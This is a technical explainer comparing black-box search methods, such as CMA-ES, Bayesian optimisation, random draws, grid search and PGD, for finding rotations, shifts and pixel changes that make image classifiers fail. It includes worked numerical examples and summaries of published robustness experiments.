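q ← (1 − c)q + √(c(2 − c)W) · s

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁qqᵀ + c₂Σ wᵢy₍ᵢ₎y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ

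where y₍ᵢ₎ = (θ₍ᵢ₎ − μ)/σ is the displacement of a successful candidate from the old centre, and c, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term keeps most of the old shape. The other two stretch the cloud along directions that have recently led to higher losses.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, adapted CMA-ES to look for failures in rendered images. Their camera search varied ten parameters: the field of view and three coordinates each for the camera's position, the point it faces and its upward direction. The search started from the camera settings of a correctly classified image, because the aim was to find a nearby failure rather than the highest loss anywhere. It ranked candidates by the model's probability for the correct label and stopped at the first wrong answer, or after 15 generations.

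### One generation with numbers

Suppose a tester runs CMA-ES on the CIFAR-10 rotation-and-shift problem, with limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels. Measuring each parameter as a fraction of its limit turns the box into a cube from −1 to 1. Hansen suggests an initial σ of 0.3 times the range, which is 0.6, or 18 degrees and 1.8 pixels. The cloud starts round and centred on the unmodified image. The seven candidates and their losses in this example are made up:

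| Angle | Sideways shift (pixels) | Vertical shift (pixels) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21° | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.586 |
| −15° | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.293 |
| −9° | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.121 |
| 12° | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 24° | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6° | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3° | −2.4 | −0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |

Every loss is below 0.69, so the correct label has more than half the probability each time and the search has not yet found a failure. The new central angle is

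0.586 × (−21) + 0.293 × (−15) + 0.121 × (−9) = −17.8 degrees

The same calculation gives shifts of 0.57 pixels horizontally and 1.62 pixels vertically. In the scaled units, the centre has moved by (−0.99, 0.32, 0.90) after dividing by σ.

With the standard constants, p has a length of 1.67, slightly above the average of 1.60 under random ranking, so the cloud grows by only 1.4%. If the next few generations keep moving in the same direction, the cloud will grow faster.

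The shape changes a little more. The variance of the sideways shift falls by 11%, and the angle and vertical shift now have a correlation of −0.19, so the next candidates will tend to combine more negative angles with more positive vertical shifts, as the two best candidates did.

This generation used seven queries, one more than one step of central differences. A budget of 300 queries would allow 42 such generations. The search can still end at a local maximum, and Hansen recommends restarting it with larger populations, which search more widely but converge more slowly.

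CMA-ES has many variants, so the name alone gives little information about how a tester ran the search. De Nobel and colleagues count more than 14 million in their software, even with the numerical constants at default values. To repeat a test, someone would also need to know the population size, initial sampling distribution, boundary rule and restart policy.

### Ranking candidates or estimating a slope

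CMA-ES uses the losses only to rank the candidates. If the highest loss in the table were 6.2 instead of 0.62, the update would be the same. The update is also the same whether a service returns the correct label's probability or its logarithm, since both give the same order.

The version of natural evolution strategies (NES) that Ilyas and colleagues used relies on the sizes of the losses, so a loss of 6.2 would dominate its gradient estimate. Evolutionary methods appear on both sides of the comparison between PGD and stochastic search, because NES estimates the gradient that PGD follows, while CMA-ES moves its cloud of samples according to the ranking of their losses.

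The mathematical boundary between natural evolution strategies (NES) and CMA-ES is less sharp. Meunier and colleagues point out that CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy can both count as NES, because their updates resemble gradient steps on the parameters of the distribution that candidates are drawn from. Exponential NES is especially close to CMA-ES. For a tester, the practical difference is how far apart the candidates are. NES usually compares settings near the current one to find the local slope, whereas CMA-ES can start with candidates spread over much of the allowed set. Park and Park therefore grouped NES with the local methods and CMA-ES with the global ones.

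### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses every earlier result to choose each new query. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the settings tried so far and their losses. For any untried setting, the Gaussian process gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty, which is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere.

An acquisition function combines the model's predicted loss and its uncertainty into one score, and the search queries the setting with the highest score. A common choice is the predicted loss plus a multiple of the uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.02 at −20 degrees, and 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.20 at 15 degrees. With a multiple of 2, the scores are 0.64 and 0.80, so the search queries 15 degrees next, even though the predicted loss is lower there. It then refits the model and repeats the calculation.

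Bayesian optimization chooses each query by evaluating an acquisition function, which takes computing time but no queries to the tested model. It is therefore most useful when queries are slow or expensive. Its basic form must run queries one at a time, whereas CMA-ES can send a whole generation at once.

The predictions rely on nearby settings having similar losses. That assumption fails when the loss jumps suddenly, as it does when Theau and Ducoffe's runway system switches to a different detection. The search may also skip a narrow failure region if the losses around it look uniformly low.

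Meunier and colleagues considered Bayesian optimisation impractical for pixel attacks because its initial round of queries grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With three parameters, that round is small.

### Staying inside the allowed set

Grid search and worst-of-k choose only allowed settings, and Bayesian optimisation can limit its next query to them too. Volpi and Murino's genetic search also stays within its list of options, because crossover and mutation only rearrange or replace listed items. But three transforms that are each harmless alone can together make an image unrecognisable. Volpi and Murino dealt with this by limiting the strength of each transform and the length of the list, rather than checking each result.

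Methods that add Gaussian noise need a separate rule for candidates outside the limits. In the worked example, the next CMA-ES distribution has a mean angle of −17.8 degrees and a standard deviation of 18.9 degrees, so about a quarter of its angles will fall below the −30 degree limit. Roughly half of all candidates will break at least one limit. The table shows how common rules handle an angle of −34 degrees.

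| Rule | Angle the model sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the candidate | A new random angle | Progress can stall when the centre is near a limit |
| Clip | −30° | Many candidates end up exactly on the limit |
| Mirror | −26° | Candidates near the limit become more common |
| Wrap round | 26° | The image changes completely unless the range is a full circle |
| Redraw that parameter uniformly | Any angle from −30° to 30° | The new angle ignores what the search has learned |
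| Clip and penalise | −30° | The tester must choose the size of the penalty |

Redrawing uses no queries, because the program can check the limits before running the model. Hansen considers redrawing sufficient when the best setting is well inside the allowed set.

Clipping is harder to use with CMA-ES than with PGD because the updates of σ and C are designed for candidates drawn from the Gaussian distribution. Hansen warns that altered candidates can make the step size grow without limit or shrink too quickly. De Nobel and colleagues therefore recalculate each altered candidate's displacement from the centre before the update.

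With a penalty, the search runs the model on the clipped setting θᵣ but gives the original candidate the score

L(θᵣ) − α|θ − θᵣ|²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss at −30 degrees is 0.80 and α is 1, a candidate at −34 degrees scores 0.78 in the scaled units. The search then updates from the original candidate, so the cloud keeps its assumed shape while the penalty pushes it back towards the allowed set.

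Another approach is to search over an unbounded number and convert it into an allowed setting. Meunier and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent for this. If the angle is set to 30 · tanh(t) degrees, it stays between −30 and 30 for every value of t. The search can approach 30 degrees but never reach it. For example, t = 2 gives 28.9 degrees and t = 3 gives 29.9.

They also adapted continuous methods to discrete choices. To decide whether to mirror an image, the search could adjust two numbers, u and v, and mirror with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ). If u is 1 and v is 0, the program mirrors 73% of the time. The same u and v can therefore produce different images and losses, which makes the ranking noisy.

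### Searching with labels only

Label-only access barely affects grid search and worst-of-k, but methods that learn from earlier results can't tell which settings are better until one causes a misclassification. Until then, a (1+1) search that rejects ties counts each draw as unsuccessful and keeps shrinking σ. With the factors given earlier, σ falls from 18 to 2.4 degrees after 20 draws. The search then examines an ever smaller area around its start, so it is likely to do worse than random draws over the whole box.

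CMA-ES ranks tied candidates arbitrarily, so its centre wanders at random. Hansen recommends stopping after a long run of ties and reconsidering the objective. His default rule would end a search over three parameters after 23 generations (161 queries) with identical best values. Ties affect Bayesian optimisation less. Its predictions are the same everywhere, so uncertainty alone determines the next query and the search spreads its points across the box, much like a grid.

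Labels are more informative when the tester applies the same setting to many images. Accuracy on 1,000 images can take 1,001 values, which is enough to guide Volpi and Murino's genetic search and would also be enough to guide CMA-ES.

### Noisy scores

If a service's scores vary slightly between identical queries, worst-of-k tends to keep a setting whose measured loss was too high by chance. This matters little if the tester only wants wrong answers, because the label shows whether the model failed on that query.

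The same error is more harmful in a (1+1) search, because a setting with an inflated loss stays at the centre and keeps better candidates from replacing it until the tester measures it again. Standard CMA-ES discards old losses after each generation and averages several candidates to find its new centre, so one inflated loss has less influence.

Wide spacing also makes the ranking less sensitive to noise. In the worked example, adjacent losses differ by at least 0.04, so errors of up to 0.005 would not change the order. Rounding the correct label's probability to two decimal places would not change it either. The same errors could reverse the estimated slope in the two-hill example. But as the cloud shrinks, the differences between candidates shrink too, and noise affects the ranking more.

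Noise can also make the cloud shrink too early. When the ranking is partly random, successive moves tend to cancel out, and the step-size rule reduces σ as it would if σ were too large. De Nobel and colleagues warn that this can stop the search before it reaches a maximum. A larger population reduces the effect but requires more queries per generation. Bayesian optimisation can include noise directly in its statistical model, but if the tester sets the noise level too low, the model fits false peaks to random variation and the search uses queries on them.

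## What theory says about query cost and the chance of finding a failure

Independent random draws are the easiest search to analyse, because the number of queries they need depends only on p, the share of the allowed set on which the model fails for a given image. In the two-hill example, p is 38%.

### The chance that random draws hit a failing region

Each draw misses the failing region with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

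1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, 100 draws have a 63% chance of finding a failure. For a 95% chance, 0.99^k must be no more than 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which means 299 draws. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws.

| Failing share p | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
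| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of transform parameters does not appear in the formula, but it can affect p. Suppose a model fails only when every parameter is in a particular half of its range. With three parameters, p is 12.5%. With ten, it is about 0.1%, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 10^−925. But if only three of the ten parameters affect whether the model fails, p is still 12.5%, and random search is no harder than with three parameters.

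The formula applies to one image at a time, and using the average p for a whole dataset overstates how often random search finds a failure. Suppose p is 20% for half the images and 0.1% for the other half, an average of about 10%. Ten draws find a failure on 89% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 45% overall, but the formula gives 65% with the average p. Later draws mostly find more failures on images that have already failed, while the images with small p still need thousands of queries.

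### How a grid compares

A grid search with m values for each of d parameters takes m^d queries. With five values per parameter, that is 125 queries for three parameters and about 9.8 million for ten.

A grid can guarantee that it finds a failing region of a certain size and shape. Suppose there are three parameters and the region is a box that covers 20% of each one's range. If the tester divides each range into five equal slices and tests every combination of their midpoints, one of the 125 points must fall inside the box, wherever it is. The box fills 0.8% of the allowed set, so random search needs 373 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. With each added parameter, both the grid and random search need about five times as many queries if the box also covers only 20% of that parameter's range.

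Random search does much better than a grid when the failing region is narrow in one direction and wide in the others. Engstrom and colleagues' 775-point grid would miss the failures at sideways shifts between 0.2 and 1.3 pixels. Those failures fill 18% of the allowed set, so fifteen random draws have a 95% chance of hitting one.

### When a gradient run pays for itself

The average number of random draws needed to find a failure, N, follows from a short argument. The first draw costs one query, and with probability 1 − p the tester is back at the start:

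N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p

The same argument works for a gradient search with random restarts. If each run uses c queries and finds a failure with probability q, the expected number of queries to find a failure is c/q. Random draws therefore need fewer queries on average when p, the probability that one draw finds a failure, is greater than q/c.

For example, a run of 50 steps with central differences over three parameters uses 300 queries. If 30% of runs succeed, the gradient search needs 1,000 queries on average to find a failure, and random search needs fewer whenever p exceeds 0.1%. The table lists this break-even value of p for other numbers of queries per run and other success rates.

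| Queries per run | 10% of runs succeed | 30% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.17% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,200 | 0.008% | 0.025% | 0.075% |

A random draw has to land on a failure, while a gradient run only has to start somewhere that leads to one. Gradient runs of c queries each therefore need fewer queries on average than random sampling if the set of starting points that lead to a failure is more than c times as large as the set of failures. This makes gradients most useful when a wide slope leads to a narrow failure. In the two-hill example, 42% of starting angles lead to the high hill and 38% are already failures, a ratio of only 1.1, so even two-query runs would need more queries than random sampling. If the model failed only in a 0.1-degree interval at the top of the same hill, p would be 0.17% and the ratio would be 250. A gradient run could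 then use up to 250 queries before random sampling became more efficient.

These calculations also apply to repeated runs of CMA-ES or a (1+1) search, with their own values of c and q. They rely on several assumptions:

- **Every run costs the same.** In practice, a successful run can stop early. If successful runs cost 100 queries and unsuccessful ones 300, the expected total falls from 1,000 to 800, and the break-even p rises to 0.125%.
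- **Restarts are independent.** If every run starts from the unmodified image and the search has no random element, the second run repeats the first.
- **The tester can keep going.** A tester with only 200 queries can't finish a 300-query run, while 200 random draws find a failure 18% of the time when p is 0.1%.
- **There is only one image.** A 30% success rate across a dataset could mean that every image has q = 0.3, in which case ten runs would succeed on 97% of them. It could also mean that 30% of images always fail and the search never succeeds on the others, in which case restarts are useless.

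A tester rarely knows p or q beforehand, but can start with random draws, which quickly find the large failing regions, and then use gradient runs only on the images where the draws found no failure. With 100 draws, the tester has at least a 95% chance of finding a failure on any given image whose p is 3% or more.

### What theory proves for convex problems

The number of queries a gradient run uses depends on how many the search needs to learn which way to move. Optimisation theory has precise results on this for convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. A tester maximises the loss, so the equivalent condition is that the loss is concave (curved the opposite way), which makes any local maximum the highest point overall.

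Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analysed methods that use function values without gradients. Their algorithm compares the value at the current point with the value a small random step away, much as SPSA does. For smooth convex functions, after k steps, its expected distance from the best value is at most roughly

2RG√d / √k

where d is the number of parameters, R limits the size of the search region and G limits the steepness of the function. With true gradients, the factor √d disappears. Getting within ε of the best value therefore takes a number of steps proportional to d/ε², compared with 1/ε² with gradients. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using such pairs of values can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, or a logarithmic factor in some settings.

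The SPSA example shows where the factor d comes from. The true slopes were (4, 1, −2), with a squared length of 16 + 1 + 4 = 21. The four possible estimates have squared lengths of 3, 147, 27 and 75. Their average is 63, which is three times the true value, and d is 3 here. The estimates are right on average but tend to be too long, so the search must take more steps, each of them shorter.

Noise can make the number of steps grow faster with dimension. The d/ε² result assumes that both values in a pair contain the same random noise, which partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Duchi and colleagues show that the number of steps can grow at least in proportion to d²/ε² when the algorithm gets only one value for each draw of the noise. The dimension factor then rises from 3 to 9 for three parameters, and from 3,072 to about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

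Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved a similar result, that random methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as standard gradient methods, where n is the number of parameters. The journal version, published under the same title (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017), gives the same bound. The bound leaves out constant factors, and in Nesterov's test on a smooth convex function, the random method took about 4n times as many iterations. Nesterov suggests that a cautious step size explains the extra factor of four.

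Nesterov also points out that a program can compute a complete gradient with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once. One-sided differences take one more query per step than there are parameters. Access to the weights therefore saves little computation with three parameters, which require four queries, but makes each step take hundreds of times less computation with 3,072 pixel values, which require 3,073.

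These convex results don't carry over to a loss with many local maxima. For smooth non-convex functions, Nesterov proves only that the search reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, in a number of steps proportional to n/ε². Here ε is the size of the gradient, not the distance from the best value. The low peak at 10 degrees in the two-hill example is a stationary point, and so are points in flat regions, so a search can stop at any of these and satisfy the theorem without finding a failure.

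Some non-convex functions allow stronger results. Tsybakov and co-authors derive rates for functions that meet the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the function's value and its best value. The gradient can then be zero only where the function reaches its best value, which rules out low peaks. The two-hill loss violates the condition at 10 degrees, where the slope is zero but the loss is 0.9 below its maximum. Engstrom and colleagues' plots show many low local maxima, which suggests that real rotation-and-shift losses violate it too.

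For a transform test, the theory is therefore most useful for estimating c, the number of queries needed to follow a slope. The tester has to measure q, the chance that the slope leads to a failure, because the theory gives no value for it.

### Searching over thousands of pixel values

When an attack changes every pixel and so has many parameters, estimating the gradient locally can take far fewer queries than random search. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to earlier queries, uses it to estimate the local gradient, and moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement. On MNIST, with 784 values to choose, it needed 216 queries on average to cause a misclassification, while random search needed 1,971. On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 values, the averages were 341 and 3,222. Standard Bayesian optimisation, which models the whole search space, needed 1,589 queries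 on MNIST and 2,563 on CIFAR-10, about a fifth fewer than random search.

Suwandi and Yin included random search only as a basic check, and a random search designed for images can do much better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, applied the keep-the-best approach of a (1+1) search to pixel changes. For attacks that limit how much each value may change, their method works as follows:

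1. Add vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that change each colour channel by the maximum amount, up or down at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change in each colour channel there to the maximum up or down.
3. Keep the new image if it lowers the margin between the correct label and its closest rival.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model's answer is wrong or the budget runs out.

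On ImageNet, this attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best attack of its kind. On standard benchmarks, it could succeed more often than white-box gradient attacks. It doesn't follow gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

Each draw in Square Attack depends on the results of earlier draws, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply. The method's success also depends on which changes it draws. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows, are particularly sensitive to them. Meunier and colleagues used a similar structure in an evolutionary search, applying the same change to every pixel in a square tile, which reduces the number of parameters. Their search succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet images with an average of 630 queries.

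These results have much less theory behind them. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a version of random search reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, provided the loss is smooth and the search region has no limits. Their guarantee is the same kind as Nesterov's for non-convex functions, but one assumption in their proof does not directly hold for the squares their attack samples.

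Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for local optima directly. They repeatedly ran a simple local search on the same image with different random seeds. The search increased randomly chosen pixel values until the model's answer was wrong, then reduced each changed value as far as it could while keeping the answer wrong. The runs ended with different changes and different objective values, and they conclude that the problem has many local optima. This is suggestive, but because the first stage stops as soon as the answer is wrong, runs that take different paths would reach the failing region at different places even if there were only one local optimum.

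They then compared seven methods that maintain a population of candidates: a genetic algorithm, Grey Wolf Optimizer, INFO, and four versions of differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Each method used 500 candidates for up to 500 iterations, or about 250,000 queries, and ran 100 times per image with default settings. The objective was the loss minus a penalty for large changes. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that succeeded when each pixel value could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

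| Method | No penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% |
| SHADE (differential evolution) | 55.8% | 89.6% |
| JADE (differential evolution) | 54.5% | 81.8% |
| Standard differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% |
| SADE (differential evolution) | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 10.4% | 62.3% |
| INFO | 53.2% | 53.2% |

With the penalty, the genetic algorithm did best by a wide margin. Without it, five of the other six methods came within 4 percentage points of the genetic algorithm, so the ranking depends heavily on the objective. On ImageNet, with the same limit and a penalty weight of 0.1, five of the seven methods succeeded every time, so success rate does little to distinguish the methods.

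Without the penalty, the paper's average count of queries before the first success in this setting is exactly 1.0 for every method, with no variation. That is implausible for single queries, but it would make sense if the count refers to iterations of 500 candidates each. In that case, every success without the penalty came in the first iteration, close to the random starting population, and hundreds of further iterations produced no more successes. Zarzecki and Arabas did not include plain random search with the same budget, so their results don't show how much the evolutionary methods improve on it.

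### When some queries cost more than others

All these comparisons treat every query as equally expensive, but an online service may penalise some queries more than others. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of someone testing a filter for explicit images on a social network. An image that gets past the filter costs one post, while an image that the filter catches also counts towards suspension of the account. They define the total cost as

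c* × (queries that still get the original label) + (queries that get a different label)

where c* is the cost of a caught image relative to one that gets through.

This changes the best way to find the boundary between correct and wrong answers. Binary search always tests the middle of the remaining interval, so about half its queries are higher-cost ones. Salmani and colleagues instead test a point closer to the known failure, dividing the interval in the ratio 1 to c*. For example, suppose a model fails at 30 degrees, the tester wants to find where failures begin to the nearest degree, and c* is 9. The first test is then at 27 degrees instead of 15. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the uneven search averages 8.1 queries with a total cost of 19.1, while binary search averages 4.9 queries with a total cost of 25.5.

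Salmani and colleagues also changed how label-only attacks estimate gradients by moving the test points further into the region where the model is wrong. In their experiments, the combined method reduced the total query cost or the size of the image change by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks.

Unequal costs matter less when the tester is looking for a first failure. Until the search finds one, every query returns the original label and costs c*, whether it comes from a random draw or a gradient estimate. Both methods' costs therefore rise by almost the same factor, and the break-even value of p hardly changes.

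## Experiments with rotation, shift and colour changes

Theory does not determine what share of the allowed transformations make a model fail, or how likely a gradient run is to end at one of them, so both have to be measured. For rotations and shifts, the main evidence on both comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who ran PGD, random draws and a grid search on the same classifiers.

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first showing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. Fawzi and Frossard's method, Manitest, computes the smallest transformation that changes a network's answer and uses its size to compare networks. ManiFool, which Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2018, looks for such a transformation by following gradients. Both methods measure how far an image has to move before the network fails, whereas Engstrom and colleagues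 fixed the range of movement and looked for any failure inside it. This let them check each search against a near-exhaustive grid. Kanbak and colleagues had no such check, so they could not tell how close ManiFool came to finding the smallest transformation.

### Ten random draws against 200 gradient steps

PGD, worst-of-10 and grid search all searched the same range of rotations and shifts. PGD took 200 steps from one random setting, worst-of-10 drew ten random settings, and grid search tested all 775 points on its grid.

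The networks were convolutional, with a small one for MNIST and larger residual networks (ResNets) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The "augmented" models in the table were trained with a random rotation and shift applied to every training image, and the "per-pixel" models were trained against small changes to individual pixels. Each entry is the percentage of images that the model classified correctly.

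| Model | Unchanged | One random draw | PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, per-pixel | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
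| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

Ten random draws found more failures than PGD on all 13 models in the full comparison, using about a fortieth of the computation. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, PGD found about a third of the failures that the grid found, while ten draws found about four-fifths. On the augmented ImageNet model, PGD found essentially no failures. Accuracy after 200 steps of PGD was 66.05%, slightly higher than on unchanged images, while the grid reduced it to 32.90%. A developer who relied on PGD would have concluded that small rotations and shifts did not affect this model.

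Ten draws can expose most of an ordinary model's failures but miss most of those that remain once training has made failures rarer. On the augmented CIFAR-10 model, they found only about a third of the failures that the grid found.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid over the angle alone, which takes 31 queries, and over the two shifts alone, which takes 25. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 24.71% with the angle search and 66.17% with the shift search. Ten random draws over all three parameters lowered it further than either search. On ImageNet, the angle search lowered accuracy slightly more than the ten draws did, to 44.98% compared with 47.83%.

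### Some images are much more fragile than others

The standard CIFAR-10 model has 60.93% accuracy after one random draw. If every image had the same 60.93% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, the share classified correctly on all ten draws would be 0.6093 to the power 10, or 0.7%. The observed figure was 20.13%, so the images can't all be equally fragile. The same calculation gives 1.0% for the standard ImageNet model, compared with an observed 47.83%, and 55% for the standard MNIST model, compared with an observed 73.32%.

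A mixture of two groups of images would reproduce the CIFAR-10 accuracies. If the model classifies four-fifths of the images correctly on about half of random draws, and the rest almost always, accuracy is 61% on one draw and 20% when the model must be right on all ten. Other mixtures would also fit, but they all need a sizeable group of images that the model rarely gets wrong on a random draw. The grid reduced accuracy to 2.80%, so it found failures on most of that group, and about 17% of the images have failures that ten draws missed.

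Such failures can be very rare. If an image fails at 8 of the 775 grid points, or about 1%, ten random draws miss the failures 90% of the time, while a search of the full grid always finds them. Other images fail over large parts of the allowed set. On MNIST, about 10% of the digits that the network originally classified correctly fail at a fifth or more of the grid points.

### Why PGD did so badly

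Engstrom and colleagues attribute the poor results of projected gradient descent to low peaks and flat regions in the loss, which they plotted for four random images from each dataset. Each plot varies the angle and the sideways shift but holds the vertical shift fixed, so a search that can also move vertically might escape some of the peaks.

For 50 random ImageNet images, the angles on the grid that produced a wrong answer are also scattered, forming separate patches with correct answers between them. A gradient that leads away from one patch may therefore lead towards another, or towards none.

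Poor local maxima don't explain all the results in the table. A search that reaches even a poor local maximum should end with a higher loss than it started with, and usually with more wrong answers. But on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, PGD's 200 gradient steps seem to have achieved nothing. On CIFAR-10, PGD started from random settings, where accuracy is about 60.93%, and finished at 62.69%. On ImageNet, accuracy after PGD was also almost the same as with random settings.

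A fault in the program could have this effect, but PGD clearly raised the loss on other models. It cut the accuracy of the per-pixel CIFAR-10 model to 33.24%, against 58.33% for one random draw, and it also beat one draw on the standard MNIST model. More likely, the loss of the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models is so uneven that its local slope predicts little about its value a few steps away. If so, how well PGD works depends on the model's training as well as on the transform.

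The scoring may also have hurt PGD. If a failure anywhere along the path had counted, including at the random start, PGD should have done at least as well as one random draw. Its slightly worse result on CIFAR-10 suggests that only the final setting counted. In a later attack on colour and rotation, Hsiung and colleagues found that the success rate fell by about 2 percentage points when they did not stop at the first failure. A difference of that size would be far too small to close the gap here, although their transforms and step sizes were different.

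### Would more starting points have helped?

PGD had one random start per image, and the paper mentions no restarts. One could fairly object that this favours worst-of-10, which had ten chances to land in a region where the model does badly, while PGD had one.

Running PGD from more starting points would almost certainly have found more failures. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, one PGD run did about as well as one random draw, so ten runs might do about as well as ten draws and reduce accuracy to roughly 20%. The ten runs would need about 4,000 passes through the model, compared with 10 for the random draws.

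The comparison with the grid doesn't depend on this guess. Two PGD runs use about 800 passes, slightly more than the grid's 775. Each run makes the CIFAR-10 model misclassify 37.31% of the images, so two runs can cause errors on at most 74.62% of them, even with no overlap. Accuracy would still be at least 25.38%, against 2.80% for the grid. The same bound is too loose for ImageNet, where the standard model gets 24% of the images wrong before any transform. If those images stay wrong in both runs, the second run can at most double the first run's 12.84-point drop in accuracy, which would leave about 50%, compared with 31.42% for the grid.

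The closest replication, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also used a single start. It ran five steps of PGD from a random setting and compared the result with the 775-point grid. One CIFAR-10 model had 91.83% accuracy on unchanged images, 89.87% under PGD and 69.74% under grid search. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the corresponding figures were 68.87%, 65.56% and 37.87%.

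These results agree with the earlier ones, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. All the models compared had been trained against the same five-step PGD, so PGD was likely to find few failures. The steps were also small, at 0.3 for the angle and 0.03 for each shift. If those are degrees and pixels, five steps cover at most 1.5 degrees of a 60-degree range.

Park and Park ran their search from three starting points using exact gradients, but they looked for the best pose rather than the worst. Neither paper repeats the rotation-and-shift comparison with several well-tuned PGD runs per image. There is strong evidence that the single-start version was a poor test, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned version could perform.

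### Cropping and empty corners

Rotating or shifting an image can push part of the object out of the frame, which might explain the wrong answers. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with enough black border that nothing was lost, and trained new models on the enlarged images. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 25.51% under ten draws and to 6.55% under the grid. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid was 15.38% with the border, lower than the 31.42% without it. Lost content therefore can't account for most of the failures.

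The way the program fills empty areas affects accuracy. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a model trained on rotated images with black corners had 59.87% accuracy under a grid search with black corners, but only 40.55% when the program filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture. A model trained with mirrored corners had 53.95% accuracy with mirrored corners and 41.46% with black ones. A tester should therefore treat the fill as part of the transform and choose one that resembles the images the model will receive in use.

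### Training on the worst of ten

Random search can also make models more robust. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower, because each image needed ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

Compared with a model trained on one random transform per image, accuracy under the grid rose from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. The model then classified several random small rotations and shifts of each input and gave the most common answer. Combined with training over a slightly wider range, this raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.5%. On ImageNet, the best combination reached 56.5%.

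PGD looks much better as a source of training examples than as a test. *Invariance-inducing regularization* added a penalty for giving different answers to two versions of the same image. With one form of this penalty, CIFAR-10 models trained on PGD examples reached 78.89% accuracy under the grid, compared with 77.34% for models trained on the worst of ten draws and 77.52% for the worst of 20. Without the penalty, ten draws did slightly better than PGD, with 71.17% against 69.74%. A training example only has to be useful on average over thousands of updates, whereas a test has to find the particular setting at which an image fails.

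### How later work ran the rotation-and-shift test

Later researchers mostly adopted the grid. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) used the 775 points as its main test and added weaker versions, including one with 135 points and one with rotations of at most 10 degrees. The weaker tests help to distinguish models when all of them fail on the full grid. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which searches for combinations of attacks, uses 125 points, with five values for each parameter. If a model fails on an image only within a few narrow ranges of rotation and shift, that grid can easily miss failures that 31 angles would find.

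A grid of 775 points still misses some transformations that cause errors. When *Invariance-inducing regularization* increased the grid to 7,500 points, accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 1 percentage point on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This is a small gain for almost ten times as many queries, but it would matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular image is safe.

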